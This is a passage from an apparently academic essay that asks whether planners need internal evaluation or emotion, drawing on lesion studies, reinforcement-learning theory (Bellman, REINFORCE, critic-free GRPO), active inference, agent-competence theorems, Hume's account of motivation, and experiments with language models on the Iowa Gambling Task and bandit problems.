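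Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage disconnects action from the emotional evaluation of rewards. These patients could meet a criterion they were given, and they seem to have kept some internal evaluation, but it no longer drove their effort. Skin conductance is rather weak evidence for that evaluation, since a person might sweat at the sight of a large sum without wanting it. The published summary also compares the patients only with people who have another disorder of the basal ganglia, so it doesn't show that their responses were normal.

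Damage to the vmPFC moderately impairs people's ability to adjust their effort to reward. Messimeris and colleagues describe an experiment in which people moved their eyes faster for larger rewards. This effect was weaker in patients with vmPFC damage, but damage to the striatum and pallidum abolishes the adjustment of effort altogether. *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward* (2016) reports that medial frontal damage can make people either more or less sensitive to reward, perhaps depending on where the damage is. It raises the possibility that the basal ganglia calculate expected rewards and the vmPFC adjusts them to the situation.

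Other work broadly supports this division. Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone‐induced Parkinsonism*, studied people with drug damage to the pallidum and the substantia nigra, another part of the same system. When deciding whether a reward was worth some effort, they were less influenced by its size than other people were, but they weighed the effort normally. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024), a larger study of vmPFC damage, found that sensitivity to reward changed only after damage to particular parts of the region. Its 25 patients were less sensitive to effort overall, and worked less hard than both comparison groups when someone else would get the reward.

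### Does the brain compute values at all?

Most of these experiments assume that the brain assigns values to options and compares them. Hayden and Niv (2021) dispute this in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They use "value" to mean a number for what an item is worth, on a single scale that covers food, money and free time. They accept that the brain can work out such numbers when it needs to, but doubt that people usually choose this way.

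People can use simpler methods that don't require an overall score for each option. Someone looking for a flat can compare the rents, take the cheaper place if the difference is large, and consider size only if the rents are similar. Hayden and Niv cite evidence that such rules predict many human choices well, including some where people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

A learner can also strengthen its tendency to choose an action without recording what the action is worth. Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The learner might end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so it always takes the third action. This policy earns the most juice available, but the strengths don't show that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

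People sometimes choose as if they had learned this way, remembering which options they used to pick but not what each was worth. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and his colleagues, participants learned which of two options brought more rewards, and which of two others brought fewer penalties. The experimenters then asked them to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. People tended to choose the punishing option, which they had learned to pick in its original pair, even though the rewarding option was worth more.

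The case for values rests on brain recordings and electrical stimulation. The same frontal areas respond to money, pleasant smells and attractive faces, and *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) describes a study in which activity in one of these areas tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces. Hayden and Niv argue that activity which rises with value may instead reflect attention or a planned action. They also point to neurons that responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Those neurons seem to encode a preference between the available options rather than a fixed value for each.

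Stimulation evidence is harder to explain away, because stimulation changes brain activity directly. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) cites stimulation experiments as evidence that values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex help cause choices. The key experiment appeared in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), shortly before Hayden and Niv's article. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) have since argued in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that the region also helps compare values. However, *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that damaging or switching off the region has had conflicting effects on choice, and that several other regions also represent value.

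Stimulation shows that activity in the region matters, but not that the activity represents worth on a single scale. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, in which neurons that encode value should respond to two offers of 0.1 ml of juice as they do to one offer of 0.2 ml, but they knew of no one who had tried it. Yu's results count against rules that would make people's preferences circular, but they don't settle whether people use a single scale, because a person can rank options transitively without assigning them numbers.

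If Hayden and Niv are right, people can manage without a common currency, but it doesn't follow that they can manage without any evaluation. The dispute therefore has limited bearing on the question of evaluative drives. A brain that only ranks the available options still treats one as better than another, which counts as internal evaluation in the sense used here. Some of Hayden and Niv's alternatives also contain a kind of value estimate. In one learning method they discuss, one component strengthens actions and another estimates future reward.

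### The patients still have values

According to the second step of the six-step argument, the patients lost valuation. These experiments suggest a more limited loss. After vmPFC damage, people's preferences vary more from one occasion to the next, and a change in what they want may not change what they do. These problems could still ruin someone's life. For example, a man whose opinion of a business partner shifts from day to day, and who carries on after learning that he should stop, could lose his savings even though he always preferred to keep them.

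The patients give some support to the claim that people need steady evaluations, and a good connection between evaluation and action, to manage their affairs. They can't support the stronger claim that an agent with no evaluations would be unable to plan, because they all still evaluate to some degree. A person without preferences would have no reason to pick one painting over another more than half the time, and even the most erratic patients whose choices Yu and colleagues published were more consistent than that. People with auto-activation deficit behave more like an agent with no evaluations, but they too seem to register when more money is at stake.

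## What planning needs in theory

Evidence from patients cannot show whether an agent that evaluated nothing could plan. Theorists can get closer to an answer, because they can describe a planner made of any material and work out what it must contain. The fourth and fifth steps of the six-step argument, which extend the patients' problem to artificial planners, depend on this kind of reasoning.

### Ten billion plans

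If a plan has ten steps and the planner has ten options at each step, there are $10^{10}$, or ten billion, possible plans. A computer that checks a million plans per second would need almost three hours to check them all. With twenty steps, it would need about three million years.

A computer fast enough to list all ten billion plans would still need a criterion for choosing among them. The criterion can be as crude as "take the first plan that ends in Rome", and someone else can supply it, but without one the planner can only pick at random.

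To finish in time, the planner must also ignore most plans without examining them, which computer scientists call pruning. If it follows up only three options at each step, 59,049 plans remain. But it needs some basis for dropping the other seven, and an obvious one is an estimate of how good each option is, which would be an internal evaluation. Whether planners need valuation in this sense depends mostly on whether they could decide what to drop in some other way.

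### The Bellman equation

Plans often overlap. Suppose the ten steps are days of driving, and each day the driver can reach any of ten towns. There are still ten billion routes, but only 910 different daily drives: ten on the first day and a hundred on each of the other nine. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman found a general way to exploit this kind of overlap. In his equation, the value of a situation is what the best available option brings at once, plus the value of the situation it leads to, averaged over what might happen:

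$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s, a, s') + v_*(s')\right]$$

Here $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives the example of an action with a 40% chance of leading to a state that brings a reward of 10. Suppose that state is worth another 5 afterwards, and that the action otherwise leads to a state worth 2 with no immediate reward. The action is then worth 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 2 = 7.2, and the planner compares this value with those of its other actions.

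The driver can apply the equation backwards. She works out the best last drive from each town, then the best ninth-day drive from each town given those results, and so on back to the start. After 910 small calculations, she has found the best of ten billion routes without guessing. But she has given every town a value for every day, so her shortcut consists of internal evaluations.

Most problems have far too many situations for this. The planner can instead look a short way ahead and let an estimate stand in for everything beyond. Imagine a carpenter who is planning ten months and has two options in each, which makes 1,024 plans. She examines only the first two months, in thousands of dollars:

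| First month | Second month | Earned so far | Estimate for the other eight months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a course (−1) | Set up a workshop (0) | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| Take a course (−1) | Do odd jobs (+2) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Take a quick job (+3) | Rush another job (+1) | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Take a quick job (+3) | Rest (0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

She should take the course and set up the workshop. If she ignored the estimates, she would choose the two quick jobs, like a short-sighted player of the Iowa Gambling Task who keeps choosing the decks that pay more per card. But her plan depends on accurate estimates. If the workshop is really worth 3 rather than 5, she should have taken the quick job and rested.

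Game programs have worked this way from the start. In 1950 Claude Shannon estimated that there are around $10^{120}$ possible chess games, too many to search, and proposed that a program look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions. He suggested 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for things like weak pawns. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned its scores instead. It started with only the rules, played millions of games against itself, and trained a network to predict who would win from a position and which moves were worth examining further. It then beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

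The rules of chess gave AlphaZero its criterion for success, and its predictions of the winner were internal evaluations. AlphaZero also output a probability for each move. These probabilities are harder to reconcile with the claim that planners need internal evaluations, because a program could choose the most probable move without scoring any position.

### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

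Policy-gradient methods train a program of that kind. The learner tries something, adds up the reward that followed each action, and adjusts its policy so that actions followed by a lot of reward become more probable. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, $G_t$ is the total reward that followed action $a_t$, and the last factor is the direction in which to move $\theta$ to make that action more probable. The learner stores no estimate of what any situation is worth.

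Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, argue that value-free methods explain several findings about animal and human choice more simply than value learning does. (Niv also wrote the case against economic values with Hayden.) *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* offers some support from an experiment in which nine mice learned to collect a reward after a signal. A REINFORCE-type model fitted their behaviour better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters. But the task was simple, and comparing one pair of models doesn't rule out every kind of value learning.

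Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, object to calling these methods "value-free". They accept that the methods don't need values to act, but point out that they need them to learn. The total $G_t$ is an estimate of the action's value from a single try. The learner discards this estimate after one use, whereas a value-based learner keeps its estimates and uses them when it acts. The immediate reward cannot replace $G_t$, because the course costs money in its first month and the carpenter would learn to avoid it.

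The one exception is when a choice does not affect which situation comes next. Then only the immediate reward matters, and value is the same as average reward. Fox and Loewenstein note that experimenters use such tasks very often, which may have made policy-gradient learning seem less dependent on value than it is. The Iowa Gambling Task is nearly such a task, since taking a card from deck B doesn't change what the other decks offer. It tests whether people can learn what options are worth, but hardly tests whether they can plan several steps ahead.

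Policy-gradient learning uses evaluation during training, in the form of reward, but the finished policy can act without it. A good agent also doesn't have to obey the Bellman equation. Fox and Loewenstein list the equation's assumptions, which include indifference to risk and a situation that the agent can fully observe. For example, a traveller who judges a holiday by its worst day can't add up the values of the separate days unless she also keeps track of the worst one so far. A policy-gradient learner could still improve her holidays from one overall rating of each.

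### Reasoning models with and without a critic

The largest test of learning without a value function comes from language models that write out long solutions to mathematical problems. The older way to train them, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network called a critic, which estimates at each point in a solution how likely it is to end well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training without one. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question 16 times and compares the answers with each other. Each answer $i$ gets the score

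$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward. For simplicity, suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four of the 16 answers are correct, each of those scores about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training then makes every word of the correct answers more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely, including any good ideas in a solution that failed later. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

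DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using a critic: it is usually about as large as the model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation, and it has to predict success from a partial solution that the model may later revise. Patel put the second reason to Sutskever, who replied that it showed a "lack of faith in deep learning".

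Later work partly supports both. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, tested how well critics judge unfinished solutions. They had a model complete each partial solution at least 128 times and counted how often it succeeded. The success rate often rose or fell sharply from one point in a solution to the next, but the critic's estimates stayed nearly flat.

Part of the reason is that ordinary training gives the critic the same target, the final grade, at every point in a solution. Li and colleagues show that the critic's average squared error then splits into two parts. If $m$ is the average of its estimates for a solution and $g$ is the grade, the error is

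$$(m - g)^2 + \text{variance of the estimates}$$

The last term penalises any variation in the critic's estimates. Suppose a solution looks doubtful at first, then improves and earns a grade of 1. A critic that estimates 0.2 and then 0.8 has a mean squared error of 0.34, which is higher than the 0.25 it would get by estimating 0.5 both times. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by training the critic on only three or four widely spaced points in each solution.

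Better critics do help. *DAPO* (2025) is an improved method without a critic, and *VAPO* (2025), by ByteDance's Seed team, is an improved method with one. Both started from the same 32-billion-parameter model. The percentages below show how the trained models did:

| Source | Model and test | Plain, no critic | Improved, no critic | Plain critic | Improved critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* and *VAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 30 | 50 | 5 | 60.4 |
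| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, seven mathematics tests | 39.3 | – | 37.6 | 45.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, seven mathematics tests | 47.9 | – | 48.5 | 50.5 |

The critic's advantage in the top row is hard to isolate because the Seed team also added several other techniques, some from *DAPO*. In the other rows, models trained with a critic that was poor at evaluating unfinished solutions were still about as good as those trained without one.

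*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without a critic in more than 1,200 runs. The runs varied in batch size, which is the number of attempts the model makes before each update. In mathematics, the best version with a critic scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher than training without one at batch sizes of 4 and 16, but training without a critic matched or beat every version with one at 1,024 and above. In longer tasks, where the model had to run commands on a computer, the critic gave a lead of up to 5.9 points with smaller batches, but all the methods scored within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048 attempts. A run with a critic took about 91 hours of processor time to reach a score that took 342 hours without one.

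This fits Sutskever's concession that a value function only saves time, with two reservations. First, the critics had access to information hidden from the model, such as the correct answer, which made their task unusually easy. Second, in a simulation of a running robot with 200 actions per attempt, training without a critic still did worse than two of the three versions with a critic, even with 65,536 attempts per update. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) also found that critics remained essential for long tasks in classic control problems. More attempts might close those gaps, but nobody has shown that they always do.

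It matters more for the question of evaluative drives that the critic, or value network, is used only in training. The finished model writes its solutions without it. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) notes that recent reasoning and agentic systems have had no value network even in training. So a system can solve hard problems without ever having had a separate component that estimates value.

Such a system can still evaluate its own reasoning. R1-Zero learned to check its work, and in one solution it broke off with "Wait, wait" and re-examined its steps. A judgement that a line of argument has gone wrong is an internal evaluation, whichever part of the network produces it. During training, an answer checker evaluated R1-Zero's answers, and the model probably learned to evaluate its own steps because this helped it produce correct answers. DeepSeek's later model, R1, also learned from reward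 models, which score answers for qualities such as helpfulness. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its models had compared.

### Copying, and searching for a described goal

A learner can also do without rewards by copying demonstrations. Training makes it more likely to do what the demonstrator did, without measuring whether that was a good idea. Evaluation still enters through the data, because the learner's performance depends on the quality of what it copies. A procedure that produces a strong chess player from grandmasters' games would produce a weak one if the games were random, and a program that copied Elliot's business decisions would repeat the ones that bankrupted him. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that people often leave reflection and checking out of the solutions they write, so a model that copies them may not learn these skills.

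Search toward a described goal needs neither rewards nor demonstrations. Someone gives the planner a test, such as "all the tiles are in order", and it tries sequences of moves until one passes. If it tries all the one-move plans, then all the two-move plans, and so on, it will find the shortest solution without estimating how promising any position is. This planner is competent, at least for small puzzles, with a supplied criterion but no internal evaluation.

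A planner can even prune its search without rating one position above another. If the goal is a single known position and the planner can work out which positions lead to it, it can search five steps forward from the start and five steps back from the goal until the two searches meet. It then examines about 200,000 sequences instead of ten billion.

Planning with a yes-or-no goal works less well when outcomes are uncertain or partly good. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maintenance robot that can satisfy its instruction by either repairing a machine or finding an engineer. To choose sensibly, the robot has to compare how likely each attempt is to succeed, and a probability of success is an estimate of how good an option is. When every plan might fail, a yes-or-no goal also gives no guidance about which failure would be better,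 because it counts a nearly fixed machine and a destroyed one equally as failures.

### Expected observations in place of reward

Some neuroscientists think that reward is the wrong starting point. In active inference, a theory Karl Friston developed, an agent has a model of what it will observe and acts to make its observations fit the model. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* presents this approach as a simpler and more flexible way to specify good behaviour, using a probability distribution over desired states. It applies the approach to a standard problem in which a car too weak to climb a hill must first back away from it to gain speed. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2011) ask whether adaptive behaviour needs reward, and conclude that an optimal policy corresponds to prior expectations about how the world will change.

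In the simplest case, it is easy to translate between surprise and reward. The surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\ln p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability the agent assigns to it. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to a normal body temperature and 0.1 to a dangerously low one. The surprises are about 0.1 and 2.3. An animal that minimises surprise will look for warmth, and so will one that receives a reward of −0.1 when its temperature is normal and −2.3 when it is low. In general, if we choose a reward $u$ and set $p(o)$ proportional to $e^{u(o)}$, the least surprising observation is the one with the most reward.

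Critics of the theory have asked why an agent that avoids surprise doesn't sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. The usual answer is that animals like us don't expect to spend our lives in dark rooms. But a prisoner who has spent years in one has good reason to predict another day of darkness, and still wants to leave. To explain this, the theory needs expectations that persist despite contrary evidence and guide action, and such expectations function as preferences.

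Active inference is therefore mostly another name for valuation, though fuller versions also lead agents to seek information that reduces their uncertainty, which a simple reward for body temperature would not. The agent still has an evaluative drive, represented in the running system as an expectation.

### What competence forces an agent to contain

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good enough at reaching many different goals, anyone who can watch its choices for enough goals can work out how the world responds to its actions. The agent receives a goal and everything that has happened so far as input, and responds with an action. The proof covers every such agent, whatever its design, whereas examples show only that certain designs work.

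The proof uses either-or goals, which work like bets. To find out how an agent expects a biased coin to behave, one could ask it to choose between "at most 30 heads in 100 tosses" and "more than 30", then raise the number and ask again. The point at which it switches gives away its estimate. If the true chance of some result is $P$, and the agent reaches every goal of up to $n$ stages at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, then the recovered estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

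$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error is at most about 0.11 for an even chance, a $\delta$ of 0.1 and goals of 51 stages, and at most about 0.03 with 501 stages. An agent that only pursues immediate results needs no such knowledge.

The theorem shows that a generally competent agent must have information about how the world works. But the goal for each task comes from outside, and nothing in the proof requires the agent to keep a goal between tasks. Richens and colleagues add that they have shown only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Similarly, an outsider with the world model and a goal could calculate how good every situation is for that goal, but this wouldn't prove that the agent calculates it.

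*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to emotion. It considers agents that can't see the whole situation and face tasks from several regimes, meaning background conditions that change which action is right. For example, berries might be safe in one season and poisonous in another but look the same in both. Nayebi proves that an agent that does well on average must have a memory that distinguishes the regimes wherever the difference matters. If the right bet succeeds at least 75% of the time in either regime, and the agent falls short of the best possible success rate by 2% on average, then its memory can confuse the regimes in at most 6% of cases.

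The theorem requires only that the animal remember the season, which is an ordinary fact. A note reading "it is autumn" would be enough. Nayebi describes such memories as persistent variables that track "latent evaluative conditions" and compares them to the bodily and emotional states that influence an animal's behaviour across many tasks. The comparison with emotion is an interpretation of the theorem, and Nayebi says he makes no claim about feelings.

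### Deciding what to think about

In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), the philosopher Ronald de Sousa gave a different reason for thinking that planners need emotion. A person who is about to cross a road knows an enormous number of facts, and almost none of them matter to the crossing. She can't check them all for relevance, because that would take too long. She also can't reason about which ones to check, because she would first have to decide what to consider in that reasoning. De Sousa proposed that emotions solve this problem by making some things stand out before reasoning begins, as when fear draws her attention to an approaching lorry.

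The regress shows that a planner needs some way to limit what it considers without deliberating about it first. The mechanism that does this need not be an emotion. AlphaZero's network picks out a few moves for closer study, and a library catalogue finds six books among a million. If we called these mechanisms emotions because they do the same job, the claim that planners need emotions would mean only that planners need a filter, which is the kind of truism Sloman objected to.

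The filter that selects relevant facts does not have to contain values of its own, though it usually depends on some. Facts are relevant to a purpose. Ice is relevant to a driver, for example, because she wants to stay on the road. AlphaZero learned which moves to consider by winning and losing games, so evaluation shaped its filter during training.

De Sousa's argument also applies to knowing when to stop deliberating, which was difficult for Damasio's patient with the appointment book. A rough rule would have been enough, such as taking the first date if none was clearly better after a minute. A computer can follow that rule using a timer, without any feelings about how long it has spent.

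### Whether belief alone can lead to action

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume held that reason alone can never move anyone to act. Modern philosophers usually express the idea in terms of belief and desire. When a belief doesn't match the world, the person should change the belief, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world gives the person some reason to change the world. On this view, a machine with complete and accurate beliefs but no desires would do nothing, since no fact it knew would give it anything to pursue.

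Hume's opponents think some beliefs can move people by themselves. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that someone who will need Italian next year can start lessons simply because she sees that she will have a reason to speak it. She does then want to learn Italian, but she wants to because she has seen that reason. John McDowell similarly held that a kind person who properly sees a friend's distress needs no separate desire to help.

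The Iowa patients who knew which decks were bad, and chose them anyway, seem to support Hume, because they had the belief but didn't act on it. Nagel's side can answer that recognising a reason moves people unless something interferes, as brain damage clearly does. Both sides can accept that the patients show judgement can fail to produce the appropriate action.

A program could store a set of facts, including "option 3 is best", and have a rule that it carries out whichever option is listed as best. Hume's followers would call the rule a desire. Their opponents could say that the rule is part of what makes the program a practical reasoner, just as a rule of logic is a way of drawing conclusions from premises and not another premise. On either view, the program has a ranking of its options and something that connects the ranking to action.

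Both are necessary, but neither is much of a drive. A user could supply the ranking for a single task and delete it afterwards. Hume's "passions" include calm ones, which produce so little feeling that people mistake them for reason. So even if Hume was right, it doesn't follow that an agent needs felt emotion or a preference that lasts from one task to the next.

### A utility function on paper

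Another argument for built-in goals is mathematical. If an agent's choices satisfy certain consistency rules, such as transitivity, theorists can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always seems to choose the action with the highest expected utility. People sometimes conclude that any rational agent must contain a utility function, and therefore have goals.

The theorems about utility functions describe behaviour, so they don't show that an agent must represent utilities internally. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, we can describe her preferences with utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or of 300, 20 and 1, but she need not have any numbers in her head. A utility function also fits a vending machine that looks up each button in a table. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever the machine does and 0 to anything else, it maximises utility perfectly,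 and we can do the same for a stone that lies still.

Richens and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks its actions at random. It may be possible to find a utility function and a set of beliefs that fit everything the agent does, but it clearly needs neither to act randomly. They also note that even an agent's perfect behaviour in one environment doesn't fully reveal its reward function, so an observer would have to see what it does in several.

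To show that an agent contains evaluations, researchers therefore have to find a state inside it that rises and falls with how good its options are, then change that state and see whether the agent's choices change as the evaluation account predicts. The vending machine would fail this test, because nothing inside it corresponds to the supposed utility. AlphaZero would pass, since altering its estimate of a position can change the move it plays. Leaving out the critic doesn't show that a trained system evaluates nothing, because evaluation may have developed elsewhere in the network.

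### Which readings the theory supports

In theory, planning requires a criterion, but the criterion doesn't have to be in any particular place. A user can state it with the task, or developers can apply it earlier, through the rewards in training or the choice of demonstrations, and produce a policy that never refers to it.

The case that planning requires internal evaluation is weaker. The puzzle solver that searches for a described goal shows that planning is possible without it, which refutes the fifth step of the six-step argument in its strictest form. But that solver works only when the problem is small and the goal is exact. When a task is long, the outcome is uncertain and partial success has value, a planner has to compare unfinished plans, and estimating how good each one is seems by far the most practical way to do that. A trained policy can avoid making these estimates only where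 its training has already settled what to do. The more a situation differs from anything in training, the less such a policy will help, so the case for internal evaluation is strongest for the open-ended problems that Elliot could not handle.

None of these results requires a standing goal. The driver's equation works for one trip, AlphaZero stops when the game ends, and the agents in Richens's theorem take a new goal each time. An agent given a project that lasts for years would have to keep its goal that long, but the goal could still come from someone else, and the agent could still drop it on request. Felt emotion does not appear in any of the proofs. A theorist could add it only by arguing that evaluation must be conscious, and the Bellman equation does not depend on whether computing it feels like anything.

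## How language models choose, and when they fail to act on what they know

If people need emotional signals to do well at the Iowa Gambling Task (IGT), a language model should play it badly unless it has such signals or a substitute for them. Several teams have tested this, and most of the models played well, often better than healthy people. In other tasks, though, models have worked out the right action and then taken a different one, which looks much more like the behaviour of patients with vmPFC damage.

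### Models at the gambling task

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models with 120 people whose average age was 19. Newer models have since overtaken all five. The models had probably read about the IGT during training, so the researchers turned the decks into treasure chests and changed the payoffs. Chests A and B still paid more per turn but lost out in the long run, and C and D were still the good ones. Each game lasted 80 rounds, and all five models did better than the people. The table shows how often each player chose the good chests in the last ten rounds, along with a memory factor:

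| Player | Chest C | Chest D | Both good chests | Memory factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 29% | 62% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 44% | 71% | 0.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 88% | 97% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 57% | 97% | 0.99 |
| o4-mini | 80% | 15% | 96% | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 39% | 97% | 0.98 |

The memory factor comes from a learning model that Li and colleagues fitted to the choices. Each chest $j$ has an expectation $E_j$. After every round, all four expectations shrink by a factor $A$, and the chosen chest's expectation also changes by the value $u$ of the latest outcome:

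$$E_j \leftarrow A\,E_j + \delta_j\,u$$

where $\delta_j$ is 1 for the chosen chest and 0 for the others. Li and colleagues call $A$ a learning rate and report that the models' rates were higher, but a high $A$ really means that old outcomes fade slowly. At the human average of 0.71, an outcome keeps about 3% of its weight after ten rounds. At DeepSeek-R1's 0.98, it keeps about 80%. Hochman and colleagues linked this kind of forgetting to damage at the rear of the vmPFC, but here healthy people show more of it than the models do.

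A loss ten times as large counted only about twice as much for the average person in the study, but about seven to nine times as much for the models. People's weaker response to the size of a loss may help explain why healthy people like deck B, where one card in ten carries an enormous penalty. Li and colleagues add that the models followed their expectations more consistently than people did, although Gemini's average on this measure matched the human average.

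A second study also found good play, but only from some models. In *Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave the decks random three-letter names and compared three models with 1,763 Chinese undergraduates. They simulated 48 players per model in a plain condition and another 48 in one that called for step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview won more than the students as a whole and about as much as the best 48 students. Those 48 were the top 3% by final winnings, so they were probably lucky as well as skilful.

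However, in the plain condition GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview repeated useless patterns of choices. Zhang and colleagues excluded these games because the models had failed to follow the instructions. Excluding them makes sense for fitting a learning model, but a person who played like this would simply have had a low score. The match with the best students therefore holds only for the conditions that Zhang and colleagues kept.

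The two studies have conflicting results on memory. Zhang and colleagues found that people combined past outcomes over time better than the models did, and suggested that somatic markers might be the reason. In Li and colleagues' data, the models appeared to do this better than people. The teams used different equations and mostly different models, so neither result is secure. If somatic markers do help people remember outcomes, the advantage was too small to show up in their winnings.

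Li and colleagues also tried a betting game with known odds. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bets part of their points on the colour of the box. People bet more when the odds were better. The models nearly always picked the likelier colour but hardly adjusted their bets, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds. In people, failing to adjust is a common sign of addiction, depression and other disorders. But every bet on the likelier colour gains points on average, so betting as much as possible gives the highest expected score, and these two models had the highest totals. Shiv's patients also gained by ignoring something that made healthy people cautious.

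### Models that rate their own happiness

Unlike these two studies, *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models how they felt. It used a different game, in which the player chose in each of 90 rounds between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three rounds, the player rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Four successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, played 30 games each, and the researchers compared them with 747 people from an earlier study.

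GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did, while the older models gambled less. But it gave losses less weight than equal gains, and its choices were more predictable than people's. Its happiness ratings rose after gains and fell after losses, as people's did. All four models reported a higher baseline mood than people, and wins and losses affected the newer models' ratings for longer.

These ratings are weak evidence of felt emotion. Human writing contains many descriptions of happy winners and unhappy losers, so a model trained on it could produce a plausible rating from the list of results alone. The ratings also don't show that mood affected any choice. To test that, researchers would have to change the mood and see whether the choices change. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) tries to do this by prompting models to imagine an emotional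 scene before they play the IGT.

### What the prompt supplies

The models had help in getting their good scores on the IGT. In their instructions, Li and colleagues gave both people and models a criterion for success by telling them that rewards add points and penalties take them away. They also gave a strong hint about how to meet it by saying that some chests are worse than others and that the way to win is to avoid the bad ones.

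The models also received a written list of every choice they had made so far, with its reward and any penalty, while the people saw only the result of each round and their running total. This is a large difference, because players of the original game can't keep an exact tally, but anyone with the full list could add up the results. The models' task was closer to calculating from a written record than to learning from experience. A fairer comparison would give people the same list.

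The experimenters' program also started every round. A patient with auto-activation deficit can work on a puzzle when an examiner hands it over, so playing well when a program starts each round doesn't require a standing goal.

It does require some internal evaluation, since a player has to combine gains and losses in some way to find the better chests. But the evaluation can be very simple. Li and colleagues compared the models with a standard algorithm called Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), and all of them except GPT-4o came close to its score. In its usual form, UCB gives each option the score

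$$\bar{x}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

and takes the option with the highest score. Here $\bar{x}_a$ is the average reward from option $a$ so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the player has tried it, and $t$ is the number of tries in total. The second term is a bonus for options the player knows little about. Suppose someone has pressed a red button ten times for an average reward of 0.5 and a green one twice for an average of 0.2. Red scores about 1.2 and green about 1.8, so the algorithm presses green to learn more about it. An option that nobody has tried gets an infinite bonus and so always comes first.

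This arithmetic scores better than a typical healthy person on the reworded IGT, and it plainly involves no emotion. So good play doesn't require emotion in general, although the game may detect a fault in how human brains make choices.

### Computing one action and taking another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used the same algorithm to look for a knowing-doing gap. They gave the language model Gemma 2 a row of buttons, each with a reward that varied randomly around its own average. The model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible, and could see its earlier presses and their rewards.

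To measure what the model knew, the researchers asked its largest version, with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted the reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, which it did 87% of the time. Even when the reasoning was correct, the model took the action it had just identified as best only 21% of the time. It made what the researchers call a greedy choice 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction).

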